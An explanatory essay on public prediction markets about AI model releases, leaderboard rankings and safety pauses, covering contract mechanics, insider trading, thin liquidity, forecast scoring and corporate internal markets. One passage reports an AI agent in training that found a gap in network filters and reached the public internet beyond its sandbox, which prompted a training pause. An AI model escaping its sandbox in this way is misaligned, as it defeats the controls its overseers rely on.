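# Should there be public prediction markets on AI releases, capabilities and safety incidents?

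## What an event contract is and what an insider can do with it

A prediction market lets people trade event contracts, which pay a fixed sum, usually $1, if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise. Most of the money goes on sport, but traders can also bet on elections, inflation figures and, increasingly, artificial intelligence. The AI contracts cover questions such as when OpenAI will release its next model, which company will lead a public ranking, and what a company will announce. Registered US exchanges, which the federal Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) supervises, listed an average of five new event contracts a year between 2006 and 2020 and about 1,600 in 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* (2026). Trading on those exchanges passed $25 billion in 2025, according to the CFTC's proposed rule,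 *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026).

AI questions are awkward to bet on because people inside a company often already know the answer. The people who set a launch date know it before anyone else and can also change it. Inside information is information that is not public and would change the price (US law calls it "material nonpublic information"), and an insider is a person who has it through a job or a position of trust.

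### How the contract works

Suppose an exchange lists a contract on whether a lab, meaning a company that trains the most advanced AI models, will release a certain model by the end of the month. A trader who buys Yes at 20 cents gets $1 if the release comes in time, a profit of 80 cents, and otherwise loses the 20 cents. Another trader has to take the other side by buying No at 80 cents, and the two payments make up the dollar that the winner collects. Polymarket, one of the two largest platforms, describes this step as converting $1 into one Yes token and one No token. The platform takes neither side, so apart from fees, traders' winnings come entirely from other traders' losses.

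Traders find each other through an order book, a list of all open offers to buy and sell. Kalshi's *The Orderbook*, a help page from the other large platform, gives an example in which the highest bid for Yes is 71 cents and the lowest offer is 74 cents. A bid of 71 cents for Yes amounts to an offer of No at 29 cents. Market makers keep standing offers to both buy and sell, and hope to earn the three-cent gap between the Yes bid and offer, called the spread. Polymarket displays the midpoint between the bid and offer as the price, or the last trade if the spread is wider than ten cents. A contract with a bid of 34 cents and an offer of 40 therefore appears as 37%, though a buyer has to pay 40 cents.

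The decision on whether the event happened, called resolution, determines who collects the dollar. Each contract has written criteria and a source for the answer, and Polymarket warns traders that it resolves contracts by these rules rather than by the title. On most Polymarket contracts, anyone may propose an outcome by posting a bond, typically $750. If nobody objects within two hours, the proposal stands. After two successive objections, holders of a crypto token called UMA vote on the outcome. A dispute takes four to six days in all.

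A contract's fine print can be surprising. Polymarket's rules for a contract on GPT-6, as republished by Polymarket Explorer, counted an open beta as a release but not a closed beta. Judging from Polymarket Explorer's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?*, Polymarket's contract on the best AI model breaks ties alphabetically as a last resort, so Google would beat xAI.

### Why people read the price as a probability

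Someone who thinks a release has a 30% chance expects to gain ten cents on each Yes contract bought at 20 cents, and has a reason to keep buying until the price reaches 30 cents. Someone who thinks the chance is 10% has the same reason to buy No. The price settles where Yes and No buying balance, and people commonly read a price of 60 cents as a 60% chance.

Contracts on the same event with different deadlines together give a rough estimate of when it will happen. Soon after Polymarket's *GPT-7 released by...?* opened, the contract for 30 June 2027 stood at 26% and the one for 31 December 2027 at 76%, which implies about a 50% chance of a release in the second half of that year. Total trading at that point was $4,679, so one trader could probably have moved either figure.

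Even in a busy market, the price needs careful interpretation. In *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, the economist Charles Manski (2005) imagined traders who disagree, are indifferent to risk, and each stake a fixed budget unrelated to their opinion. Traders whose own estimate is above the price spend their whole budget on Yes, and those whose estimate is below it spend it all on No. For each pair of contracts, the Yes buyer pays the price and the No buyer pays the rest of a dollar. At a price of 20 cents, Yes buyers therefore supply 20% of the money, so 20% of traders put the chance above 20% and 80% put it below. More generally, the price B solves B = P(q > B), where P(q > B) is the share of traders whose own probability q is above B.

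That equation doesn't determine the average belief. If the 80% think a release is impossible and the other 20% think it barely more than 20% likely, the average is about 4%. If the 80% put it just under 20% and the rest are certain of it, the average is about 36%. Manski's general bounds are B² and 2B − B². They are furthest apart at a price of 50 cents, where the average belief could be anything from 25% to 75%.

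*Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities* (Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2006) replied that in a broad class of models the price is close to the traders' mean belief. The economics blog Marginal Revolution, in *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004), called Manski's paper "something of a red herring", on the grounds that defenders of these markets had claimed that prices predict events well, not that they equal anyone's average opinion. The blog's reply is more useful because a track record can show whether prices predict events well. The test is calibration, which is how closely prices match the frequency of outcomes. If prices are well calibrated, about 70% of contracts priced at 70 cents should pay out.

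*Different Markets, Different Regulatory Priorities*, by the law professors Macey and Enriques (2026), cites a study of more than 300,000 Kalshi contracts by Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, who found that prices were informative but that cheap contracts paid off less often than their prices implied. Bartlett and O'Hara (2026), in *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, analyzed 41.6 million Kalshi trades and found that in contracts about a single company or person, Yes was overpriced across the whole range of prices. A contract on one lab's release is of this type, so a price of 20 cents on it probably means a chance somewhat below 20%.

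### Four platforms

Polymarket settles its trades on a blockchain, a shared public ledger. According to *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market*, it has used the Polygon blockchain and USDC, a digital currency that tracks the dollar, since 2021. Anyone can read the ledger and follow what an account does, but accounts are pseudonymous, so the ledger doesn't show who owns them. For example, Polymarket Explorer's list of trades in the GPT-6 contract includes one of about 522 Yes contracts at 7.7 cents by an account identified only by a string beginning 0xf27d.

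Kalshi is an exchange registered with the CFTC, so federal rules govern what it may list. Bartlett and O'Hara note that Kalshi has sanctioned traders at least twice for using nonpublic information.

The other two platforms don't take real-money bets. Metaculus says that it "ultimately is not" a prediction market. Its users state probabilities directly, and the site combines them into a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. Forecasters earn scores for accuracy and can win cash only in tournaments. Manifold runs a market in a play currency called mana, which users can't exchange for cash. Anyone can create a question there, and its creator normally decides how it resolves.

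### Four kinds of AI question

Bets on AI differ in who knows the answer early and in who can change it. Bets on model releases are the simplest kind. The GPT-7 contract pays if OpenAI makes a model with "GPT" in its name and a version number of 7 or higher available to the general public by the deadline. The launch team knows the date first, then the people it has to tell, such as outside testers, business partners and journalists under embargo. Executives can move the date, and so can anyone whose approval the launch needs.

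A capability threshold is a score or a feat that some model must reach. The contract in Polymarket Explorer's *Will any AI model reach ___ Overall Arena Score by December 31?* resolves from Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes between pairs of answers. A lab that has tested an unreleased model can roughly predict how it will score, and the leaderboard's operators can see the votes as they arrive. The lab can hold the model back or tune it to please voters. The operators can change how they compute the score, and if they closed the leaderboard permanently, the contract would resolve to No. But because any lab's model can reach the threshold, no single company knows everything that could decide the contract.

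A hypothetical contract on a safety incident could pay out if a lab confirms by 31 December that outsiders have stolen the weights of one of its models, the numbers that make up the trained system. The thieves would know first. The lab's security staff may find out weeks later, followed by its lawyers, the investigators it hires and perhaps a government agency. The thieves can also cause the event themselves, as can an employee who lets them in. The lab can influence the outcome less conspicuously by choosing when to confirm the theft, because a statement on 2 January instead of 30 December changes which traders get paid.

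The people who know a lab's decisions in advance are largely the people who can change them. *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* is a contract page in the Solflare crypto wallet. AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Under the rules, the contract pays if OpenAI *announces* by the end of 2029 that it has attained AGI, and OpenAI is the source for resolution. The listed price of 44% is therefore a forecast of whether OpenAI will make that announcement. OpenAI's leaders would be the first to know about the announcement and would also decide whether to make it.

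### An employee buys 10,000 contracts

Suppose the contract on a release by the end of the month is trading at 20 cents, with a best bid of 19 and a best offer of 21 (these figures are invented). An employee of the lab knows that the launch is set for the 28th and buys 10,000 Yes contracts. Fewer than 10,000 are on offer at 21 cents, so the employee buys the rest at higher prices.

| Contracts | Price of Yes | Employee pays | Sellers lose if the model ships |
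|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 21 cents | $420 | $1,580 |
| 3,000 | 26 cents | $780 | $2,220 |
| 3,000 | 32 cents | $960 | $2,040 |
| 2,000 | 42 cents | $840 | $1,160 |
| 10,000 | 30 cents on average | $3,000 | $7,000 |

The lab ships the model on the 28th, the contracts pay $10,000, and the employee is $7,000 ahead. The money comes from the people who sold to the employee, some of them market makers and some ordinary traders who thought a release unlikely. Economists call losses to a better-informed trader adverse selection. They are larger here than in the stock market, where a dealer who sells to a better-informed buyer typically loses a few cents as the price drifts. Bartlett and O'Hara point out that market makers in event contracts usually hold their positions until resolution, and so lose the full difference between their sale price and $1. Those who sold at 21 cents lose 79 cents a contract.

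Some of these sellers would have lost anyway, since offering at 21 cents was a mistake no matter who bought. The offers at 42 cents, however, might well have found no buyer without the employee. Sellers can also recover their losses from other customers. Bartlett and O'Hara found that market makers on Kalshi earned 1.91 cents per contract on questions about a single company or person, despite the informed traders, because enough other customers overpaid for Yes. Part of an insider's profit may therefore ultimately come from small bettors who never traded with the insider.

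A member of the public who checks the page in the morning sees 20%. The insider's order uses up the cheap offers and moves the price to about 40%, roughly a quarter of the way to the truth. The public cannot tell whether the buyer was an insider or a fan with $3,000. The price climbs further if other traders think the buyer knows something and buy too, but if they think the buyer is just a fan, they sell, the price falls back and the public learns very little.

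In at least one real case, inside information moved a contract's price. Before the Super Bowl of February 2026, Kalshi had a contract on whether Jeff Bezos would attend. Bartlett and O'Hara, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, recount that his stepson mentioned the family's plans at a fraternity event and that fraternity members bought No. The price of Yes fell from about 70 cents to 30, and the contract resolved to No.

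### The case for such markets, and three risks

A prediction market gives people who know something valuable a reason to share it with strangers, which they seldom have otherwise. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Prediction Market FAQ*, either the market is at least as good as the best expert over the long run, or anyone can get rich by betting on what the expert says. Macey and Enriques treat the price as the only product a prediction market makes. Informed trading means trading on better information or analysis than the market has, whether or not doing so breaks a duty, and it usually makes the price more accurate. Manifold, a play-money market, once described insider trading as "not only allowed, but encouraged" in its *Community FAQ* (2022). Its example was an employee who knows what a company is about to decide, though the employer's rules on disclosure still applied. For AI, the hope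 is that such trading would give the public early notice of a launch, a jump in capability or an accident that a lab would rather keep to itself.

The employee in the example, though, traded on someone else's secret. Using confidential information for personal gain in breach of a duty to its owner is misappropriation, and it may harm the employer as well as the traders on the other side of the contract.

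A second risk is that somebody changes the outcome to win. If the employee could have delayed the launch until the 1st of the next month, buying 10,000 No contracts at 80 cents would have made a profit of $2,000, and everyone else would have got the model later. This is outcome manipulation. It differs from price manipulation, in which a trader pushes the price away from what the evidence supports without changing the event.

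The third risk is that an insider's trades leak information through the price. A rival lab that sees the price double in an afternoon gets a hint about the launch without having to bribe or hack anyone. Leaking a launch date is fairly harmless, but a similar jump in a contract about an undisclosed security breach could alert other attackers before the vulnerability is fixed.

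## The AI markets that already exist

The largest AI contracts are bets on which company will lead a public leaderboard on a given day. Others are bets on when a model will be released, how much a lab will be worth when it goes public, or what its managers will decide. The contracts most directly related to safety are bets on whether a lab will pause its training.

### What people can bet on

By late June 2026, traders had traded $2.08 million on Polymarket's contract on whether Anthropic would have the best AI model at the end of that month, according to Polymarket Explorer. Polymarket also has contracts on which company will be best on a particular day and which will come second. The contract on second place in December 2025 drew $2.0 million across 18 possible answers, according to Accrue, a site that republishes such contracts.

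Polymarket usually opens several contracts on a release at once, each with a different deadline. Its *OpenAI’s Astra released by…?* (2026) opened on 1 August 2026, the day OpenAI disclosed the name of its next major model, and soon had five deadlines from mid-August to the end of October. It resolves mainly on official information from OpenAI, backed by press reports. The amount of money in these markets varies widely, even for a single model. One contract on whether GPT-5.6 would come out by 15 June 2026 drew $226,000, according to Polymarket Explorer. In Bitget Wallet's *When will GPT-5.6 be released?*, traders picked the release week instead, and the market showed total trading of only about $6,000 in May.

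Some contracts concern a lab's finances, such as Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* Others depend on a decision by one company or even one person. In June 2026 traders could bet on whether Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 would be restored for US customers by 1 July. Polymarket's *Will Ari Weinstein leave OpenAI by December 31, 2026?* put the chance of a departure at 16%. Orrery, which tracks Polymarket prices, showed a contract on OpenAI announcing AGI by the end of 2026 at 14 cents in May, with no recent trades.

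The main safety market is Kalshi's *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons*, which covers OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and xAI and runs to the end of 2026.

| Question | Price of Yes | Total traded | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has the best model at the end of June 2026 | 93% (June 2026) | $2,080,000 | Polymarket Explorer |
| OpenAI sells shares to the public by 30 June 2026 | about 0% (June 2026) | $654,000 | Polymarket Explorer |
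| Anthropic's value at its share sale is $1.50–1.75 trillion | 66% (autumn 2026) | $319,365 for all eight answers | Polymarket |
| OpenAI releases Astra by 30 September 2026 | 78% (August 2026) | $161,418 for all five deadlines | Polymarket |
| Claude Fable 5 returns for US customers by 1 July 2026 | 78% (June 2026) | $82,300 | Polymarket Explorer |
| One of four labs pauses research for safety before 2027 | 13% (June 2026) | $27,258 (February 2026) | Solflare for the price, Kalshi for the total |

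The trading totals make these markets look bigger than they are. A contract that changes hands five times is counted five times, and plenty of the trading is on outcomes that nobody expects. As of June 2026, Polymarket Explorer had recorded $638,000 of trading in the contract on Alibaba having the best model, while its price was practically zero. One of the answers for December 2025, which began as a placeholder called "Company B", drew $447,000 from 531 traders in 7,154 transactions, or about $62 a transaction, according to Polymarket Explorer.

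### How little it takes to move a price

Some AI contracts trade so little that small sums could move their prices. On 25 April 2026, a contract on GPT-6 being released by 30 September was priced at 57 cents, down 14.5 cents in a day. Orrery's *Will GPT-6 be released by September 30, 2026?* put that day's trading at $141. In June, the contract's latest trades included one worth 83 cents and another worth $4.42. Value the Markets' *OpenAI Executive Changes Impact Market Outlook for GPT-5.5 Release* estimated that $170 would move the price of one GPT-5.5 deadline contract by five points. Value the Markets' *Analysis of Google's Gemini API Updates and Market Implications* estimated that $60 would do the same for a contract on AI rankings with $11 of daily trading. In June, a contract on whether any model would reach a leaderboard score of 1520 by the end of September was priced at 39 cents on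 a day with no trades, according to Orrery's *Will any AI model reach 1520 Overall Arena Score*.

In a busy market, traders would quickly close gaps between related prices. In mid-August 2026, the Astra contract for 15 September stood at 40 cents, while the contract on GPT-6 by the same date stood at 21 cents, with $10.64 of trading in a day, according to Orrery's *Will GPT-6 be released by September 15, 2026?* Someone who bought Yes on GPT-6 at 21 cents and No on Astra at 60 would have paid 81 cents and received at least a dollar unless OpenAI released Astra in time and it didn't count as GPT-6. (OpenAI ended up naming the model GPT-6 Astra.) Traders may have thought that exception had a 19% chance, but more likely hardly anyone was looking, since the GPT-6 contract had only about $1,100 of liquidity and the profit would have been small.

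This weakens the main argument for such markets, that they pay people to reveal what they know. An analyst who spends a week studying OpenAI's release habits and finds that a price is off by 20 points may earn about $100. That is enough to attract a hobbyist or someone who already knows the answer.

A thin market can still forecast well, though, because traders need little money to correct a wrong price. *Whether Is Not When* (Fan, Sun and Zhao, 2026) examined Polymarket contracts on 208 geopolitical events that happened and found no sign that the more heavily traded contracts gave earlier warning.

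### Contracts that a leaderboard decides

Polymarket settles its contracts on which AI model is best using Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes. Voters compare answers without knowing which models wrote them. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, began as a side project at the University of California, Berkeley, and is now a company, according to Contrary Research's *LMArena*.

Traders benefit because anyone can look up the answer, but "best" then means whatever the table shows under particular settings at a particular moment. Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of October?* specified noon Eastern time on 31 October 2025, with style control switched off. Style control is a statistical adjustment for length and formatting, which can win votes regardless of content. Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of December?* applied the adjustment, so two contracts with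 almost the same title could have paid out on different companies.

Ties matter too, because leading models often score within a few points of each other. The October contract settled ties alphabetically, whereas Accrue's *Which companies will have a #1 AI model this year?* counted any company that held or shared first place at any time before the deadline. A price of 93% for Anthropic is a forecast about whose answers visitors to one website will prefer. It tells an official only a little about which lab has the most dangerous model or the best one at writing software.

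Contracts that resolve from company statements and press reports leave more room for dispute. The clearest example is from outside AI. In July 2025 Polymarket had a contract on whether Andy Byron would leave as chief executive of Astronomer, a software company. According to Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution*, traders twice proposed an outcome on 18 July and others twice objected, which sent the matter to a vote of UMA token holders. Polymarket said the conditions for Yes had not yet been met. The next day Astronomer confirmed that Byron had resigned, and the price went to 100 cents, but nobody could collect yet. UMA's voters judge a proposal on what was known at submission, so they had to settle the premature proposals before anyone could submit a correct one.

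An AI launch can easily go the same way. Willison (2026) noted in *GPT‑6 Astra* that OpenAI released the model on 3 September 2026 to "a limited set of organizations" and promised it to paying ChatGPT users over the coming days. Polymarket's rules exclude any form of private access, so a trader who proposed Yes that afternoon would have been too early, even though the launch was widely reported.

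### How to score a forecast

In March 2025 Polymarket reported that its prices were 90.4% accurate a month before resolution. Fan and colleagues explain that the company counted a price as correct if it was on the right side of 50%. But 74% of Polymarket's settled Yes/No contracts ended in No, so a forecaster who always said No would be right that often without ever warning of an event. Fan and colleagues recommend also reporting recall, which is the share of actual events that the market had priced at 50% or more beforehand.

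Both measures treat 51% and 99% as the same forecast, but the Brier score, a standard measure in forecasting research, distinguishes between them. It is the average, over all contracts, of the squared difference between the price in dollars and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). A perfect forecaster scores 0, one who always says 50% scores 0.25, and one who is always certain and wrong scores 1.

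The table uses the Astra contracts as an example. It is based on their prices in mid-August, about a week after OpenAI said it had slowed the release over cybersecurity risks, and on the assumption that the public rollout in September kept to OpenAI's schedule.

| Deadline | Traded | Price | Released in time? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 August | $63,225 | 1% | No | 0.000 |
| 31 August | $46,116 | 13% | No | 0.017 |
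| 15 September | $13,473 | 40% | Yes | 0.360 |
| 30 September | $27,965 | 78% | Yes | 0.048 |
| 31 October | $10,639 | 89% | Yes | 0.012 |

The prices were on the right side of 50% for four of the five deadlines, recall was two out of three, and the Brier score was about 0.09. That is respectable, but all five prices concern one launch, so they amount to a single test. Nearly all of the error comes from the 15 September contract, because traders were fairly sure that Astra was coming but much less sure of the week. *OpenAI新AI模型數週內問世* (2026), a Taiwanese news report from 商傳媒, says they had raised that contract to about 59% by 19 August, a better forecast made two weeks before the launch.

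### Likely is not the same as soon

Fan and colleagues tried to measure this difference between knowing whether an event will happen and knowing when. They collected all 1.24 billion trades on Polymarket between November 2022 and September 2026, and grouped contracts on the same event with different deadlines into "deadline ladders". They then treated each ladder as a single forecast of the event's date.

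They first split each price into two factors. The first, π, is the price of the contract with the last deadline, which gives the chance that the event happens by then. The second, G, is the price of an earlier contract divided by π, which gives the chance that the event happens by the earlier deadline if it happens by the last one. On 21 February 2026, a week before the US struck Iran, the contract for a strike by 28 February stood at 20 cents and the one for 31 December at 75 cents. Traders therefore put the chance of a strike by 31 December at 75%, and the chance that such a strike would come by 28 February at 0.20/0.75, or about 27%.

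To measure how much the prices revealed, Fan and colleagues use the logarithm, in base 2, of the probability that the ladder gave to what actually happened. Because that probability is a product of the two parts, its logarithm is a sum:

log₂(probability of the outcome) = score for whether + score for when

They compare each part with a simple reference forecast. The reference for "whether" is how often such events happen, and the reference for "when" uses the market's own π but spreads it over the remaining days with the same chance each day. A gain of one bit means the market gave the true outcome twice the probability the reference did. Over 12,573 daily readings of the ladders, prices gained 0.25 bits on whether the event would happen and only 0.04 on when. About an eighth of the information in the prices was about timing, and the margin of error on the timing part includes zero.

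Prices gave poor warning of sudden events. One day before the first news report, the most traded contract stood at 50% or more for only 56% of the geopolitical events, compared with all 51 interest-rate decisions by central banks, whose dates are known in advance. For 50 events, contracts with at least two different deadlines were still trading the day before, but their prices implied a date within three days of the real one in only 11 cases.

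Accuracy also depends on which price a reader uses. To judge whether an event will happen in the next seven days, a reader might look at the contract with the nearest deadline after that. Those single contracts had a Brier score of 0.062, while estimates from the whole ladder scored 0.033. But an event followed within seven days on only 3.9% of the days, so a forecaster who knew that rate and predicted 3.9% every day would have scored about 0.038, better than the single contracts and only slightly worse than the whole ladder.

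Fan and colleagues studied wars, ceasefires and diplomacy. The dates of AI launches may well be easier to predict, because a lab plans a launch weeks ahead, tells its partners and sometimes announces it. Applying their method to the Astra prices of mid-August gives a mildly encouraging result. The gap between the prices for 31 August and 15 September implied a 27% chance of a launch in the first half of September. A forecaster who knew only that Astra had an 89% chance of appearing by the end of October, and spread it evenly day by day, would have given that period about 21%. The market's gain over this forecaster is a third of a bit, more than the average of 0.11 bits that Fan and colleagues found for events that did happen.

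The differences among their own events support the same conclusion. The median price a day beforehand was 97 cents for talks, meetings and calls, which somebody has to arrange, and 32 cents for military strikes. A product launch is more like a meeting, but a decision to cancel a launch, or to stop training after an accident, is likely to be as hard to foresee as a strike. Those decisions matter more for AI policy.

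### Did prices move before the news?

GPT-5.5 is a case in which they did. The contract for a release by 23 April 2026 reached 93%, up from 64% a week earlier, as Miller (2026), in *Market Odds Surge for GPT-5.5 Release Amid Speculation and Leaks*, reported, and OpenAI released the model on that date. Miller attributes the jump to a leak from Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. If so, the market repeated within hours what attentive users had already noticed, which is useful to someone who doesn't follow such leaks. (Some trades before other launches look more suspicious, and the evidence on those is a subject of its own.)

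In late September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*. Polymarket's *GPT Astra 6.1+ released by...?* (2026) had opened on 4 September, with a release by 31 October at 29% and one by 31 December at 74%. Only $1 had been traded at that point, so these were opening quotes that reflected no one's judgment, and the 29% is not evidence that traders foresaw the cancellation. The quotes also cannot show whether anyone traded on the failed tests later in the month.

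Even if that contract had been heavily traded, its price would have been hard to interpret. It pays for any Astra model numbered 6.1 or higher, so a lab can scrap one version, ship the next and still have the contract resolve to Yes. A fall in the price would also have looked the same whether the cause was a failed honesty test, a shortage of chips or a change in marketing plans. The public would have learned of a delay but not the reason for it, which is what a regulator would care about.

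Kalshi had the right question about training pauses open long in advance. Its contract pays if any of the four labs has paused development or training "on any model", or any other AI research, for safety reasons. Traders thought this unlikely. In June 2026 the price was 10% on ClearMarket's *Will any major AI company pause research for safety reasons before 2027?* and 13% on Solflare. ClearMarket recorded $4 of trading in a day.

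OpenAI then halted development twice in three months, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026). The first halt came in July, after the disclosure of a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face. The second followed an incident on 20 September, described in *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (IANS, 2026). An AI agent in training, which was supposed to see only a stored copy of the web, found a gap in the network filters and reached the public internet. OpenAI stopped that training run and later paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models until it had checked the repair. It announced the pause on 25 September.

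Kalshi's terms, read plainly, cover either halt. A 10% forecast for an event that happens gets a Brier score of 0.81. One miss like this doesn't prove that the market was badly calibrated, since one in ten contracts at that price should pay out. But anyone who relied on the price in June would have been unprepared for what happened in July.

The June prices predate the September incident, so they can't show whether anyone traded on it during the five days before OpenAI announced the pause. If Kalshi accepted the July halt as a pause, the contract had already paid out and was no longer trading. In any case, the rules that Solflare reproduces bar employees of the four labs, and anyone else with inside information, from trading. If everyone obeys them, the price can reflect only what outsiders can work out, and outsiders had little chance of guessing that a network filter would fail.

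The question became popular after the September pause. On 10 October, Polymarket posted an advertisement giving a 40% chance that Anthropic would pause its training by the end of the month. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026) passed the post on to investors. Four months earlier, traders on Kalshi had put the chance that any of four labs would pause in the rest of the year at 13% at most. The two contracts have different terms, but the contrast suggests that traders took the possibility seriously only after a lab had paused.

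A release contract also leaves out a model's capabilities. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, which left the benchmark almost no room to measure further progress. The Astra ladder had given the public a fair idea of when the model would arrive, but no idea of how well it would score. A contract on the score could have done that, although the people running the test at OpenAI would have known the answer first.

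### What a policymaker gets from other forecasts

Forecasts without money at stake cover some of the same topics. In May 2025 Manifold's *[Metaculus] Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause* stood at 12% for an announcement before 2026. The question was copied from Metaculus and used the Metaculus resolution. A year later Manifold's *Will a major tech company publicly pause or limit AI development* stood at 25% for 2026, against Kalshi's 10 to 13%. This gap is weak evidence on whether play money forecasts better than real money, because the second Manifold question also counts delays to product releases, which makes Yes easier to reach, and almost nobody had traded on it.

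The comparison suggests that Kalshi's real-money price was not obviously better than an estimate from unpaid volunteers. Only $4 changed hands in a day, so traders had little of the financial incentive that is supposed to set prediction markets apart. The advantage should be greater where a lot of money is at stake, as with the leaderboard contracts, but governments need the least help with those questions because the leaderboard is public and changes little from week to week.

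Experts in a survey can give reasons for their answers, and they can address questions that no contract could settle, such as how likely a lab's safety measures are to fail in the next decade or what would happen if a law passed. A survey also can't leak a launch date through a sudden price move. But surveys are slow. OpenAI announced Astra on 1 August, slowed it on 7 August and launched it on 3 September, which would hardly have left time to send out a questionnaire and collect the answers. Polymarket's price for mid-September moved by 19 points within about a week. Survey respondents also lose nothing by being wrong, and a lab's own experts may have reasons to slant their answers.

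AI forecasters, which are language models that search the news and estimate probabilities, could fill some of the gaps. A model can produce a fresh estimate for each of a thousand obscure questions every morning, including those on which no one would bet more than $4. It also has no bets of its own to bias its estimates, although it may repeat the market price if it finds it. These systems are hard to compare with traders. Fan and colleagues point out that the usual benchmarks score language models on one Polymarket contract at a time, which mixes up skill at predicting whether something happens and when. A model could score well by recognizing that most things don't happen by the deadline. When Fan and colleagues trained a simpler statistical model on the price ladders, its warnings were no better than those they read directly from the prices.

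An official who wants to know when a model will be released would do reasonably well to look at the market prices for all the listed dates and check how much money has been bet on them. People at the lab have the best information about a pause or a failed safety test. If a rule required them to report it, the official would find out sooner than from a market and would also learn the reason.

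## Companies that ran markets for their own staff

A company can let its employees bet on a launch or a failed test to find out what they know about it. In an internal market, insiders are the intended traders and nobody outside the company sees the price. *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2008) lists 20 firms besides Google whose internal markets had become public knowledge, including Microsoft, Pfizer and Siemens.

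Internal markets appeal to managers because staff often have reasons to keep quiet about what they know. A sales team that expects a strong quarter may not mention it if a higher forecast would mean a higher quota, and an engineer may not want to be the one who tells the boss that a project is late. A market gives both a small reward for being right.

### Sales forecasts at Hewlett-Packard

Hewlett-Packard and the California Institute of Technology ran 12 of these markets between October 1996 and May 1999. *Information Aggregation Mechanisms* (Chen and Plott, 2002) reports that 11 were about a product's monthly sales, usually three months ahead, and one was about the staff's profit-sharing bonus. Each had between 7 and 26 active traders. Most worked in marketing or finance, but the organizers added about five people from the company's laboratories who knew little about the products, so that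 the others would have someone to trade with. Trading lasted a week, at lunchtime and outside office hours, because managers didn't want it to distract people from work. The company supplied the contracts and a small amount of cash, so nobody risked their own money.

The organizers divided the possible sales figures into eight to ten ranges, and the contract for the correct range paid $1. To turn the prices into a forecast, they averaged the prices in roughly the last half of the trades, giving larger trades more weight. The averages always added up to more than a dollar, so the organizers scaled them down to total 100%. Suppose the contracts for 0–100, 100–200 and 200–300 units averaged 22, 55 and 33 cents. Dividing each by the total of $1.10 gives probabilities of 20%, 50% and 30%. Multiplying each probability by the midpoint of its range and adding the results gives a forecast of 0.2 ×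 50 + 0.5 × 150 + 0.3 × 250, or 160 units.

Hewlett-Packard had made an official forecast in eight of the 12 cases, and the market was closer in six of those eight.

| Product and date of trading | Official forecast | Market forecast | Actual sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, November 1996 | 249 | 230 | 220 |
| B, January 1997 | 1,838 | 1,794 | 1,152 |
| B, May 1997 | 90 | 97 | 128 |
| C, May 1997 | 1,681 | 1,690 | 1,840 |
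| D, May 1997 | 1,501 | 1,512 | 2,210 |
| C, June 1997 | 2,084 | 1,861 | 2,002 |
| D, June 1997 | 1,786 | 1,746 | 1,788 |
| E, June 1997 | 119 | 125 | 166 |

The market's record of six wins in eight comparisons overstates its advantage over the official forecasts. Its average error was 20%, against 22% for the official forecasts, and several of its wins were close to ties. All but two of the comparisons come from the same two weeks of trading, so one surprise in the computer business could have decided several of them. However, Chen and Plott had heard that managers sometimes used the market when they drew up the official forecast, which would make the two forecasts more alike.

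The market did better at showing whether the official forecast was too high or too low. Chen and Plott found that actual sales fell on the side of the official figure that traders had considered more likely all eight times, though once by only two units. Part of the explanation may be that Hewlett-Packard also used the official forecast to measure quotas and set pay, so managers had reasons to pick a number other than their best guess.

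*A Parimutuel-like Mechanism from Information Aggregation* describes later field tests at Intel, which had similar results. Staff forecasts of near-term sales were more accurate than the official ones 59% of the time.

### Google, Ford and Firm X

Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2015), in *Corporate Prediction Markets*, studied much bigger markets at Google, Ford and a basic-materials conglomerate that they called Firm X. An earlier draft, Cowgill and Zitzewitz's *Corporate Prediction Markets* (2013), named Firm X as Koch Industries and gave these figures:

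| | Google | Ford | Firm X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | April 2005 – September 2007 | May – December 2010 | March 2008 – January 2013 |
| Questions | 270 | 149 | 1,345 |
| Traders | 1,465 | 902 | 57 |
| Trades | 70,706 | 9,258 | 12,655 |
| Reward | Raffle with $10,000 in prizes each quarter | Raffle for a few $100 gift certificates | Recognition only |
| Reduction in squared error against experts | 27% | 26% | 8–9% |

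The last row compares the market's average squared error with that of the company's own experts. The largest reduction reported in the published article is 25%. Because the errors are squared, this means the market's typical miss was about 13% smaller.

Ford's expert was harder to beat than Google's. Ford employed a specialist to forecast weekly sales because the company planned its production around them. Beating that forecast is impressive, but with only 78 comparisons, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in ten. At Google, the "expert" was usually a product manager whom the organizers had asked to split the possible outcomes into five equally likely ranges. The market's lead is too large to be luck, but the product manager may not have spent long on the task.

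Google's staff traded in a play currency called Goobles, which the company exchanged for raffle tickets at the end of each quarter. The raffle gave people less reason to gamble on long shots than a single prize for the top trader would have. Most of the serious questions were about the company's quarterly goals, such as how many users Gmail would have or whether a product would launch on time. About a third of the questions were for fun, including one on how good the new Star Wars film would be. Trading in the fun and serious markets rose and fell together, so the fun ones may have helped keep people interested.

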